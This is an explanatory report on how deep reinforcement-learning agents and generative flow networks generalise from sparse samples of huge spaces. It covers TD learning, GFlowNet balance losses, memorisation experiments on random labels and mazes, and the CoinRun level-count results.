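# Generalisation of deep networks under sparse reward and in combinatorial generation: the evidence from reinforcement learning

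## What does it mean to generalise from a small sample of a very large space?

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give correct outputs for inputs it was not trained on. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the outputs for the training inputs are close to the desired ones. Although training uses only those inputs, networks often do well on others too, because the same parameters produce every output, and an update for one input also changes the outputs for similar inputs. Much of the research on generalisation concerns supervised learning, where people supply a fixed set of inputs with the correct outputs.

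Reinforcement learning (RL) and combinatorial generation depend more heavily on generalisation. In RL, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In combinatorial generation, a model assembles an object such as a molecule, a graph or a proof from small parts, and the finished object receives a score. In both settings, the model usually collects its own experience during training, which covers a very small part of the situations or objects it could have encountered.

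A benchmark from drug research gives an idea of how small. The task is to design antimicrobial peptides, which are short proteins that kill microbes. Each position in the chain takes one of 20 amino acids, and a chain has at most 50 positions. The number of chains of full length is

$$20^{50} = 2^{50} \times 10^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{65}.$$

*Beyond the Proxy* (2025), which uses this benchmark, gives a size of the same order and describes the regions of high reward as extremely sparse. A training run that tries a million different chains covers about $9 \times 10^{-60}$ of the space. Even a machine that had checked a billion chains every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about $4 \times 10^{-39}$ of it.

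The benchmark comes from Jain and colleagues' *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022), where the measured data are scarcer still. Their procedure starts from 3,219 peptides with antimicrobial activity and 4,611 without, then proposes 1,000 candidates in each of ten rounds, for a total of 17,830 sequences. The paper's second task uses DNA sequences of eight letters from an alphabet of four. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, and the starting data contain 32,898 of them, about half. Success on the DNA task is therefore weak evidence about the peptide task, although both are sequence design tasks.

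### States, policies and values

RL problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, such as a position in a game or a half-built molecule, and takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a reward $r$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over it is the return. Many methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number at or just below 1, once for every step of delay. Standard RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

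The value function of a policy is the return to expect from a given state onwards:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Values at neighbouring states constrain one another. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next, a relation known as Bellman's equation. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), derives temporal-difference (TD) learning from it. After each step, TD learning moves the estimate for the old state a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

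$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big].$$

The target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, or just $r$ if the episode ends there, as in the version of the algorithm that *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives. The value $V(s')$ is itself an estimate. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* uses the word bootstrapping for updating estimates from other estimates without waiting for the final outcome.

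A corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the far end illustrates the rule. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and all three values starting at 0, the first walk down the corridor changes only the last state's value, to 0.5. Each of the next two walks extends the reward's effect back by one state, so the values are 0, 0.25 and 0.75 after the second walk and 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875 after the third.

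That example stores $V$ in a table, where changing one entry doesn't affect the others. A table with $10^{65}$ entries is too large to store, so a network is used instead. Updating the network at one state also changes its estimates at many others, often including the $V(s')$ used in the update's target. Researchers use the term interference when an update on one input changes the output for another, which can help or harm.

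Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the theorem behind them, which in its usual form puts the direction of steepest improvement in expected return $J$ proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,q_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $q_\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$. In words: raise the probability of each action in proportion to what it earned. In the simplest version the measured return of the episode stands in for $q_\pi$ and there is no bootstrapping. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates $q_\pi$ and may learn by TD. Either way the signal comes from reward. Under a sparse reward, one that is zero for almost all attempts, a batch of failed attempts contributes measured returns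 of zero and the simplest version does not move at all.

### Families of environments and four senses of "unseen"

For a long time RL researchers trained an agent on a game and then tested it on the same game, which in supervised learning would count as testing on the training set. Separating training from testing requires many environments that share rules but differ in detail. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) describes such a family as a contextual Markov decision process. This is a Markov decision process with an added context $c$, which stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes. The context can be a random seed, an identifier or a list of physical parameters. It may affect the starting state, how actions change the state, the reward and what the agent observes, but not the set of available actions.

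Kirk and colleagues use Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games from OpenAI, as their running example. Each game is one family, and each seed produces one level. In the standard protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed seeds, then plays levels from the full distribution of seeds without further learning. Its performance on these test levels is its zero-shot generalisation. The generalisation gap is the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and warn against relying on the gap alone, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

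They also point out that the definition does not guarantee that generalisation is possible. It is easy to construct families of levels in which one level carries no information about the next, and no learning method can generalise there. Success depends on a further assumption about what the levels have in common, which benchmark designers often leave unstated.

"Unseen" has at least four meanings in this literature, and evidence about one of them may have little bearing on another.

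| Label | What changes after training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New state | Nothing in the environment; the agent arrives at a state it never visited | A peptide that the generator never built |
| New level | The context, which comes from the same distribution as before | A Procgen seed outside the 200 |
| Larger instance | The size or length of the problem | A taller stack of blocks than any in training |
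| Shifted distribution | The process that produces the contexts | A robot policy that moves from simulation to the real world |

Kirk and colleagues leave the new-state case out of their survey because it is the older concern of RL within a single environment. However, it is the case that matters most for peptides and molecules, where there is one environment with fixed rules and the difficulty lies in its size. The larger-instance case corresponds to what they call productivity, a term from research on language for the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training. It has its own label here because the rules stay the same and only the size grows, so a model that had learned the rules should also work on larger instances. It could also be classed as shifted distribution, since a training process that never produces a tall stack has a different distribution from one that does. The rest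 of this report uses these labels for its results.

### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model that builds objects step by step so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to its reward. An object with reward 4 should appear twice as often as one with reward 2. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), with drug discovery in mind. Chemists want to test many different good molecules in the laboratory, partly because the computed score only roughly predicts the real measurement.

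The states of a GFlowNet are partly built objects. Construction starts from an empty state $s_0$, each action adds a part, and no action removes one, so the possible steps form a graph without loops. Flow through this graph is like water that enters at $s_0$ and runs along the steps to the finished objects. The flow $F(s \to s')$ is the amount that passes along one step, and $F(s)$ is the total through a state. The flows are in balance when as much water leaves every intermediate state as enters it, and the amount that arrives at each finished object $x$ equals its reward $R(x)$. The amount that enters at $s_0$, written $Z$, then equals the sum of all the rewards.

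From the flows come two sets of probabilities. The forward policy picks the next step in proportion to the water that takes it, and the backward policy gives the share of a state's water that came from each possible predecessor. The water along a step therefore equals the flow through the earlier state times the forward probability, and also the flow through the later state times the backward probability:

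$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) \;=\; F(s \to s') \;=\; F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s').$$

If the flows balance, the forward policy samples each finished object $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$. To see this, suppose that construction passes through each predecessor $p$ of a state $s$ with probability $F(p)/Z$. It then passes through $s$ with probability $\sum_p \frac{F(p)}{Z} \cdot \frac{F(p \to s)}{F(p)} = \frac{F(s)}{Z}$. This formula holds at $s_0$, where the probability is 1, so by induction it holds at every state. For a finished object, $F(x) = R(x)$, which gives the result.

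Nobody can compute these flows in a large space, since $Z$ alone is a sum over every object. A network estimates them, and training penalises imbalance wherever the model happens to go. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues compared the water entering and leaving each visited state. Two later losses are now standard alongside that one. Detailed balance looks at a single step. The two products in the equation above should agree, and the loss is the squared logarithm of their ratio:

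$$\mathcal{L}_{DB}(s,s') = \left(\log \frac{F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s)}{F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s')}\right)^2,$$

with $R(s')$ in place of $F(s')$ when $s'$ is a finished object. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, multiplied the condition out along a whole construction sequence $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n = x$, so that the intermediate flows cancel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TB} = \left(\log \frac{Z \prod_{t} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x) \prod_{t} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2.$$

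Detailed balance resembles TD learning, while trajectory balance resembles learning from complete episodes. At intermediate steps, detailed balance compares two of the network's own estimates, so information about the reward spreads back one step at a time, as in the corridor. Trajectory balance uses an actual reward to train every step of the sequence at once. Whitammer and colleagues proposed it because the local losses were slow to assign credit over long sequences, and it converged faster in their experiments.

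### A space with four strings

A small example is the set of two-letter strings of A and B, built from left to right, with rewards of 1 for AA, 1 for AB, 2 for BA and 4 for BB. The total reward $Z$ is 8. The flow through the partial string A is $1 + 1 = 2$, and the flow through B is $2 + 4 = 6$. The first letter is therefore B with probability 6/8. After a B, the second letter is B with probability 4/6, so BB appears with probability $\frac{6}{8} \times \frac{4}{6} = \frac{4}{8}$, its share of the total reward. Each string has only one construction order here, so every backward probability is 1 and has no effect on the losses.

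Suppose training starts with a network that gives each letter probability 1/2 at both steps and already estimates $Z$ as 8. The numerator of the trajectory-balance fraction is then $8 \times \frac14 = 2$ for every string. For BB, with reward 4, the loss is $(\ln \frac{2}{4})^2 \approx 0.48$, and the update raises the string's probability. For AA and AB the loss is also 0.48, but the update lowers their probabilities. For BA the loss is exactly zero, although both probabilities along its path are wrong. The first should be 6/8 and the second 2/6, but the two errors cancel when the probabilities are multiplied. Balance on one sequence therefore doesn't show that the probabilities along it are correct, and correct sampling is guaranteed only when every sequence is balanced.

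The backward policy matters when one object can be built in several orders. Suppose letter order is irrelevant, so that AB and BA are a single object with reward 3, while AA still has reward 1 and BB has 4. A method that treats each order as a separate object counts the mixed pair twice and produces it with probability 6/11 instead of the correct 3/8. A GFlowNet with an even backward policy sends 1.5 units of flow to the mixed pair through A and 1.5 through B. The flow through A is then 2.5, the flow through B is 5.5, and the mixed pair receives 3 of the 8 units. An uneven split would give the same probabilities, so the correct flows are unique only if the backward policy is fixed. A model can assemble a molecule in many orders, and Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues showed that double counting can favour larger molecules by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of construction steps.

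In the ordered-string example, if the model has built only AA, AB and BA, the reward of BB is an unknown $r$. The flow through B is $2 + r$ and the total flow is $4 + r$, so the first letter should be B with probability $(2+r)/(4+r)$. This probability is 51 per cent if $r = 0.1$ and 98 per cent if $r = 100$. For every positive $r$ there is a policy with zero trajectory-balance loss on all three visited strings, so the loss on these strings does not determine which policy is correct. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a small loss bounds the sampling error only where the training samples cover the places on which the model may be wrong.

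The network's value for BB has to come from the other three strings. A table with one entry per string would leave BB at its arbitrary starting value, but a network shares parameters between strings, so its output for BB changes as it fits the other three. The simplest pattern in the visible rewards is that a leading B doubles the reward and the second letter has no effect, which gives BB a reward of 2. Getting the true reward of 4 would take a further rule, that a second B doubles the reward if it follows a first, and no visible string is evidence for or against that rule.

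The mistake also affects probabilities other than that of BB. With $r = 2$, the model starts with B 4/6 of the time instead of the correct 6/8, and it produces AA with probability 1/6 instead of 1/8, even though it was trained on the reward of AA and fits it perfectly.

### The hypothesis, and how far the comparison with RL goes

Real spaces have $10^{16}$ or $10^{65}$ hidden strings instead of one. The hypothesis behind GFlowNets is that networks learn structure shared by visited and unvisited objects, and so assign roughly the right probability to objects the model has never built. Papers usually credit this hypothesis to Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues, whose 2021 paper left it mostly implicit. They trained on up to a million molecules in a space of up to $10^{16}$ states, noted that the training samples must cover the space well enough for generalisation, and deliberately left points out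 of the data in a small grid experiment to test generalisation. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) stated the hypothesis explicitly, attributed it to the 2021 paper and tested it. A later section covers their results.

The older way to sample from a very large space is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk from object to object that can take impractically long to get from one region of high reward to another. A GFlowNet replaces this walk with a long training run, in which it has to generalise from the objects it has seen. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Yoshua Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) concede that the training would be just as intractable if the high-reward regions had no common structure, because a learner would then have almost no chance of guessing where new ones lie.

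The hypothesis therefore requires that the reward has structure and that the network extends the visible part of that structure in the right direction. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. The rewards of the four strings follow a rule, for example, but the obvious extrapolation from three of them gives the wrong answer for the fourth.

The mathematics is close enough to RL that evidence from one field can, with some care, inform the other. A flow resembles a value, since both summarise the rewards ahead of a state. The 2021 training objective deliberately copies the way TD learning enforces Bellman's equation, so it may also share TD learning's weaknesses. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues list bootstrapping as a limitation and report that the loss never reached zero on the molecule task, which they compare to the behaviour of value-based RL on Atari games.

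Ordinary RL and GFlowNets have different goals. Ordinary RL does best by putting all its probability on the single best object, while a GFlowNet has to reproduce the whole distribution. The 2021 experiments show the effect of this difference. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 separate peaks of reward, soft actor-critic, a widely used RL algorithm, found at most 10 of them. On molecules, the 1,000 best finds of another standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, had an average pairwise similarity of 0.62, against 0.44 for the GFlowNet. Matching the distribution also makes generalisation a stricter requirement, because a GFlowNet that is badly wrong about most of the space has failed at its task, while an RL agent with the same errors can still collect a high return.

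Even this difference narrows if the RL objective includes a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation). Whitammer and colleagues note that when every object has just one construction order, as with strings written left to right, GFlowNet training is equivalent to RL with a suitable bonus. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) covers objects with several construction orders, for which the reward must first be corrected. It matches the detailed balance loss with soft Q-learning and the trajectory balance loss with path consistency learning. Peptides fall under the single-order case, as does text that a language model writes one token at a time. This includes text written under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though the usual aim of RLVR is to maximise reward.

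Like RL agents, GFlowNets gather their own data, so comparing them with supervised learning can mislead. The model's current estimates determine which objects it queries next, and an error can therefore persist for lack of data. With an estimate of 2 for BB, the model would still produce BB a third of the time, so it would see the true reward and correct the estimate almost at once. But if a network puts the flow into some region of peptide space at a billionth of its true value, the model may never propose a sequence from there. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues guarded against this by drawing 5 per cent of training actions at random, which is ample for a grid of a few thousand cells but covers almost none of a space of $10^{65}$ sequences. In an online tutorial, Yoshua Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) argue that underfitting is the real danger and overfitting need not be a worry, because the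 model can query the reward as often as the computing budget allows and has no fixed dataset to memorise. That is fair as far as fixed datasets go, but it does not address errors in regions the model never samples.

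## Do deep reinforcement-learning agents memorise their training environments?

A high training score alone doesn't show whether a network has learned a rule that also covers other cases or stored the answer to each training case separately. Researchers in supervised learning therefore tested how much a network can store by removing every rule from the data and seeing whether training still succeeded.

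### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph's content gave no clue to its label, and left the training procedure unchanged. The network still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training photographs. On new photographs it scored 10 per cent, the rate of guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 86 per cent. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95 per cent of about a million random labels.

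The random labels stayed the same on every pass through the data, which made it possible to memorise them. In a control experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the random labels changed on every pass, and accuracy in predicting them stayed at chance.

The 2016 result ruled out one explanation of why networks generalise, which is that they are too limited to memorise their data. Learning theory expresses such limits through quantities like the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions $\mathcal{H}$:

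$$R_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

Here the $x_i$ are the $n$ training inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is a random label of $+1$ or $-1$. The formula measures how well, on average, the best function in the set can fit random labels. A small value guarantees that training and test performance are close. For a network that can fit any labelling, the value is 1, which guarantees nothing about how close they are. The formula does not use the true labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that scored 86 per cent from the one that scored 10 per cent.

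A network that can memorise does not necessarily memorise real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on data in which only some of the labels were random. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. The networks learned the simple shared patterns before the exceptions. Arpit and colleagues also trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, some images were classified correctly nearly every time and others almost never, while on noise the images differed much less in difficulty. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

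When a memorising network is given inputs it wasn't trained on, its answers are confident but depend on its random starting parameters. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on new ones, and this disagreement grew during training even as each network became more confident. Networks trained on the true labels agreed on both the training images and the new ones.

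### Ten to ten thousand mazes

It wasn't obvious that RL agents would memorise as readily as image classifiers, because their networks are often smaller and one level of a game supplies many different states, so there is more data per parameter. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018), which has the same first author as the random-label paper, tested this with agents in grid mazes.

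Each maze contains five objects. The agent gains 1 point for each of two diamonds, loses 1 point each for a bomb and a thunderbolt, and gains 0.1 points for a key, which ends the episode. It also loses 1 point if it has not taken the key after 200 steps, and 0.01 points each time it tries to walk into a wall. The best possible score is 2.1. The easiest mazes are empty rooms of 9 by 9 cells. Two harder kinds are 13 by 13 cells and have scattered blocks or tunnels.

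The experimenters used separate level seeds for training and testing, and used an actor-critic method to train agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. Throughout training, an extra copy of the agent played the test levels without contributing any updates.

For the random-reward version, the experimenters flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability $p$, independently in every training level. The level's seed also determined the flips, so an object kept its value whenever the agent returned to that level. At $p = 0.5$, a diamond is equally likely to add or subtract a point, so an agent can score well only by remembering each maze. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and left the test levels unchanged.

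These are the scores in the empty rooms, averaged over the three convolutional agents with the best training results in each setting:

| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random rewards ($p = 0.5$): training | Random rewards ($p = 0.5$): test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
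| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent scored perfectly in training, but test scores ranged from −0.1 to 2.1. An agent that always reached the key but chose blindly among the other objects would average about 0.1 on the test levels. With random rewards, the agents memorised about 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, but 10,000 only in part.

At $p = 0.2$, the levels still follow a rule, with exceptions. Agents trained on 1,000 such levels scored 2.0 in training and 1.1 on the test levels. With 10,000 levels, the training score dropped to 1.6 and the test score rose to 1.5. The larger set contained more exceptions than the network could store, and the agents relied more on the rule.

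A greater capacity to memorise did not make generalisation worse when Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole maze, so it starts with a bias towards treating a diamond the same way wherever it lies. This bias is correct under normal rewards, and after 1,000 levels the convolutional agents scored 2.0 on the test levels, against 1.6 for the fully connected ones. A larger convolutional network also memorised 10,000 random mazes better than the fully connected one, scoring 1.6 against 1.3, and it kept its advantage on normal test levels. Whether an agent generalises therefore depends on how well the network's biases match the task, and its capacity to memorise is a poor predictor.

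### Why random slips do not expose memorisation

RL researchers already knew of one kind of memorisation. Many Atari games in the standard simulator were deterministic, so the same sequence of button presses always gave the same result. A search algorithm called Brute exploited this by finding good sequences without looking at the screen, and in 2015 it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. The usual remedy was to add randomness. With sticky actions, the game sometimes ignores the agent's chosen action $a_t$ and executes the previous choice:

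$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\zeta,\\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \zeta.\end{cases}$$

A common setting is $\zeta = 0.25$. Another remedy is to start each episode from a random position.

Sticky actions and random starts both stop Brute from working, because after one deviation the rest of its action sequence no longer fits the game. Neither reliably stopped the maze agents from memorising. Agents trained with one or both still fitted empty-room mazes with random rewards almost perfectly, although random starts raised test scores a little. Adding either kind of randomness to the training levels after training also failed to reveal memorisation, because agents that did badly on new levels still scored highly on the training levels.

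Zhang and colleagues traced the reason by following individual agents. One agent, trained on 10 tunnel mazes, collected everything in a training maze, even with sticky actions. In an unseen maze it took a nearby object and then stayed in one corner until time ran out. The network chooses each action from the current position, so if a sticky action moves the agent off its path, it chooses again from the neighbouring cell. The agent had already visited most of those cells while exploring during training. Zhang and colleagues call what it had learned a "soft" lookup table. The agent reached the best score, apart from small penalties, even at $\zeta = 0.99$, when the game nearly always executes its previous choice, because the right direction one step ago is usually still right.

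A random start far from the usual one did reveal memorisation in this agent, which got stuck in a training maze it could otherwise solve. But random starts did not reveal memorisation in another agent, trained on 1,000 random-reward mazes. That agent had learned to navigate from anywhere but had also memorised which objects were valuable in each maze, so only its navigation generalised. Sticky actions and random starts test an agent in new states of a familiar level (see the earlier table). Success on these tests is weak evidence that it can handle a new level, and the reliable check is to test it on held-out levels.

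### Continuous control and natural images

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) studied whether agents memorise environments where positions and speeds vary continuously, as in simulated robotics, rather than mazes with few positions and discrete moves. They trained agents on 1 to 100 random seeds, which set the starting conditions, and tested them on 100 others.

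On most of these tasks, agents needed surprisingly few training seeds to generalise. In one task, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. Average test reward was −101 with one training seed, −53 with five and −50 with a hundred. Generalising was much harder with five boxes and an extra input indicating the correct one, and a generalisation gap remained even with 100 training seeds.

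Amy Zhang and her co-authors also tested agents with random rewards. They divided the state space into three regions, for instance by the angle of a pole the agent must balance. In each region, with a chosen probability, they multiplied the reward by a random number between −1 and 1 that stayed fixed for a given seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the altered rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds learned the true reward instead, but their performance collapsed when every region was altered. Zhang and her colleagues acknowledge that the pole task is a lenient test, because any positive reward encourages the agent to keep the pole up, which is also the original goal. Agents could memorise fewer than 100 seeds in this test, compared with 1,000 mazes, but that may also be because training was much shorter, at 10,000 episodes for the pole and up to a billion steps for the mazes.

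With the same physics, the agent showed clear overfitting when it saw the pole as pixels, but no visible overfitting when it received the pole's position and speed as four numbers.

Another task used photographs and handwritten digits. The agent started at the centre of a hidden image, uncovered a small square with each move and guessed the class. Even after training on 10,000 images, it did better on training images than on test images, and for the digits this gap was wider than for a network that saw the whole image at once. A large enough network also memorised random labels for all 10,000 digits. Amy Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast with simulated tasks to simulators having little noise and few misleading patterns. But their comparison changes the task as well as the source of the images, so the pole experiment is better evidence that observations matter.

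### A clock that predicts progress

An agent with rich observations has more details it can learn to rely on. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that rely on a detail that correlates with progress during training but isn't part of the game's rules. Their example is *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the character runs to the right and earns reward for distance. The training set had 47 levels and the test set 11.

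Maps of which pixels affected the agent's decisions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. When Song and colleagues showed the agent only the scoreboard, it still reached the same training reward. When they covered the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

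An agent can learn to use a timer instead of the view of the game. Suppose a pit lies 12 seconds' run from the start and the agent always runs at the same speed. The rules "jump at the pit" and "jump at 0:12" then produce the same behaviour and reward. On a level where the pit comes after 9 seconds, an agent that follows the timer rule falls in.

Song and colleagues describe what the agent sees as a combination of two functions of the true state $s$:

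$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The part $f$ has the same meaning on every level, while $g_\theta$ changes with the level $\theta$. Suppose, for example, that the correct action is the number $s$, and the agent sees $x = s$ and $y = c\,s$, where $c$ depends on the level. The policy is $a = w_1 x + w_2 y$. On a single training level with $c = 1$, every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ always gives the correct action. Starting from zero, gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both weights equally and stops at one half each. On a new level with $c = -1$, the action is then $\tfrac12 s - \tfrac12 s = 0$ in every state. If training had included both levels, only $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ would have fitted them.

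Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot remove the unwanted component in a one-step linear control problem. In longer simulated problems, the generalisation gap grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

They also ran a memorisation test in which the agent saw only $g_\theta$. Of three convolutional networks, the smallest could memorise 30 levels, the middle one could memorise 2, and the largest could not memorise even 2. The largest generalised best, both in these artificial tasks and in CoinRun, a platform game covered in the next section. In the mazes, a larger convolutional network memorised more and still generalised well. Across the two studies, neither parameter count nor the ability to memorise predicts generalisation.

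### When memorisation is harmless

Memorisation is not a problem for an agent that will only ever meet its training environment. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues make a similar point about people, whose muscle memory is efficient but fails after small changes. Learning to ride a bicycle with reversed steering, for example, can take months.

The argument is sound when the agent's output is useful on its own. If training is meant to find one proof, and a program can check that proof, it does not matter whether the network could have found another. The argument is also sound when the agent will keep being used in a closed environment, provided that nothing the policy relies on changes and that training has covered the states that will arise. Using the agent in its training environment does not guarantee this coverage. For a peptide generator, for example, almost every peptide is a new state.

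The first condition is hard to confirm from outside, because the agent may rely on something its designers never considered. This has happened with Atari agents, which have long been trained and tested on the same games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the games' memory to create variations, most of them easier than the originals. In the table-tennis game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents used the paddle's height to judge the ball's. One variation makes the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents that depend on the paddle do worse, even though the ball behaves as before.

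Blüml and colleagues compared the agents with more than 120 people, who practised each original game for 10 to 15 minutes. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with a sticky-action probability of 0.25, the standard safeguard. On 15 variations of the games, people improved on 13, did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on another. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. Its average across a wider set of variations was still above the human expert level, so an agent can lose much of its score and still play well. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels coped well with colour changes but still lost much of their score on most changes to the rules of play. The variations differ in distribution from the games the agents trained on, so the results are evidence of reliance on shortcuts more than of memorised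 levels.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The original finding still holds where training lacks variety. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with proximal policy optimisation in a single fixed environment kept improving there, but their reward stayed low in environments with different masses, friction or gravity. Language-model agents show a milder form of the problem. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that after RL in one environment, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points in unseen environments, much less than in the environment they had trained in.

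Robotics has had the same evaluation problem as Atari, though mostly with policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. Recent models score well above 90 per cent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects according to written instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes such scores largely to "rote memorization". It introduces a modified version of the benchmark that changes the objects, their positions, the instructions, the task or the surroundings. A model in *Beyond Which* (2026) scored 98.9 per cent on LIBERO and 62.2 per cent on LIBERO-PRO.

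Even 62.2 per cent may overstate generalisation. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that new object appearances and reworded instructions leave the layout and the task unchanged, so a robot that replays its training movements still succeeds. Its method places every object at random during training, so that remembered movements no longer work. As objects moved further from their usual places, the resulting policy's performance fell far more slowly than that of a strong existing model.

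Random rewards can raise a pretrained language model's accuracy on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers to arithmetic problems by coin toss and measured accuracy on held-out problems. They trained two versions of one model, from before and after the start of a later phase of pretraining, on exactly the same answers and rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent in its best run and by a mean of 4.5 points over 16 runs, while the earlier version never exceeded 9.5 per cent. The coin tosses contained no information about which answers were correct, so the improvement must have drawn on abilities the model had already acquired in pretraining. In the mazes, by contrast, random rewards made success on new levels impossible by design, so a high training score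 proved memorisation.

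## How much variety in training is enough, and what else narrows the gap?

In the grid mazes of the previous section, agents trained on 10 levels failed on new ones, while agents trained on 10,000 did as well on new levels as on their training levels. Those mazes were small and simple, and agents might need many more levels to generalise in a game with moving enemies and varied scenery. To measure how many, researchers needed games with an almost unlimited supply of levels.

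Procedural generation provides that supply, because each random seed gives a level with its own layout, obstacles and often colours and backgrounds. As in the Procgen protocol described earlier, the agent trains on a fixed set of seeds and is tested on the full range. There are $2^{32}$ possible seeds, so test levels rarely repeat training levels. After training on 16,000 levels, the chance that at least one of 10,000 random test levels is a repeat is about 4 per cent.

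### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a platform game called CoinRun for this purpose. The character starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward. (Because the coin always lies at the end, success does not show that the agent is pursuing the coin itself, a problem for a later section.)

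The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Each trained for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an endless supply with a new level every episode. Some agents used a small three-layer convolutional network, long a standard choice for Atari games, and others used a deeper network from the IMPALA agent. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

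| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: test | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
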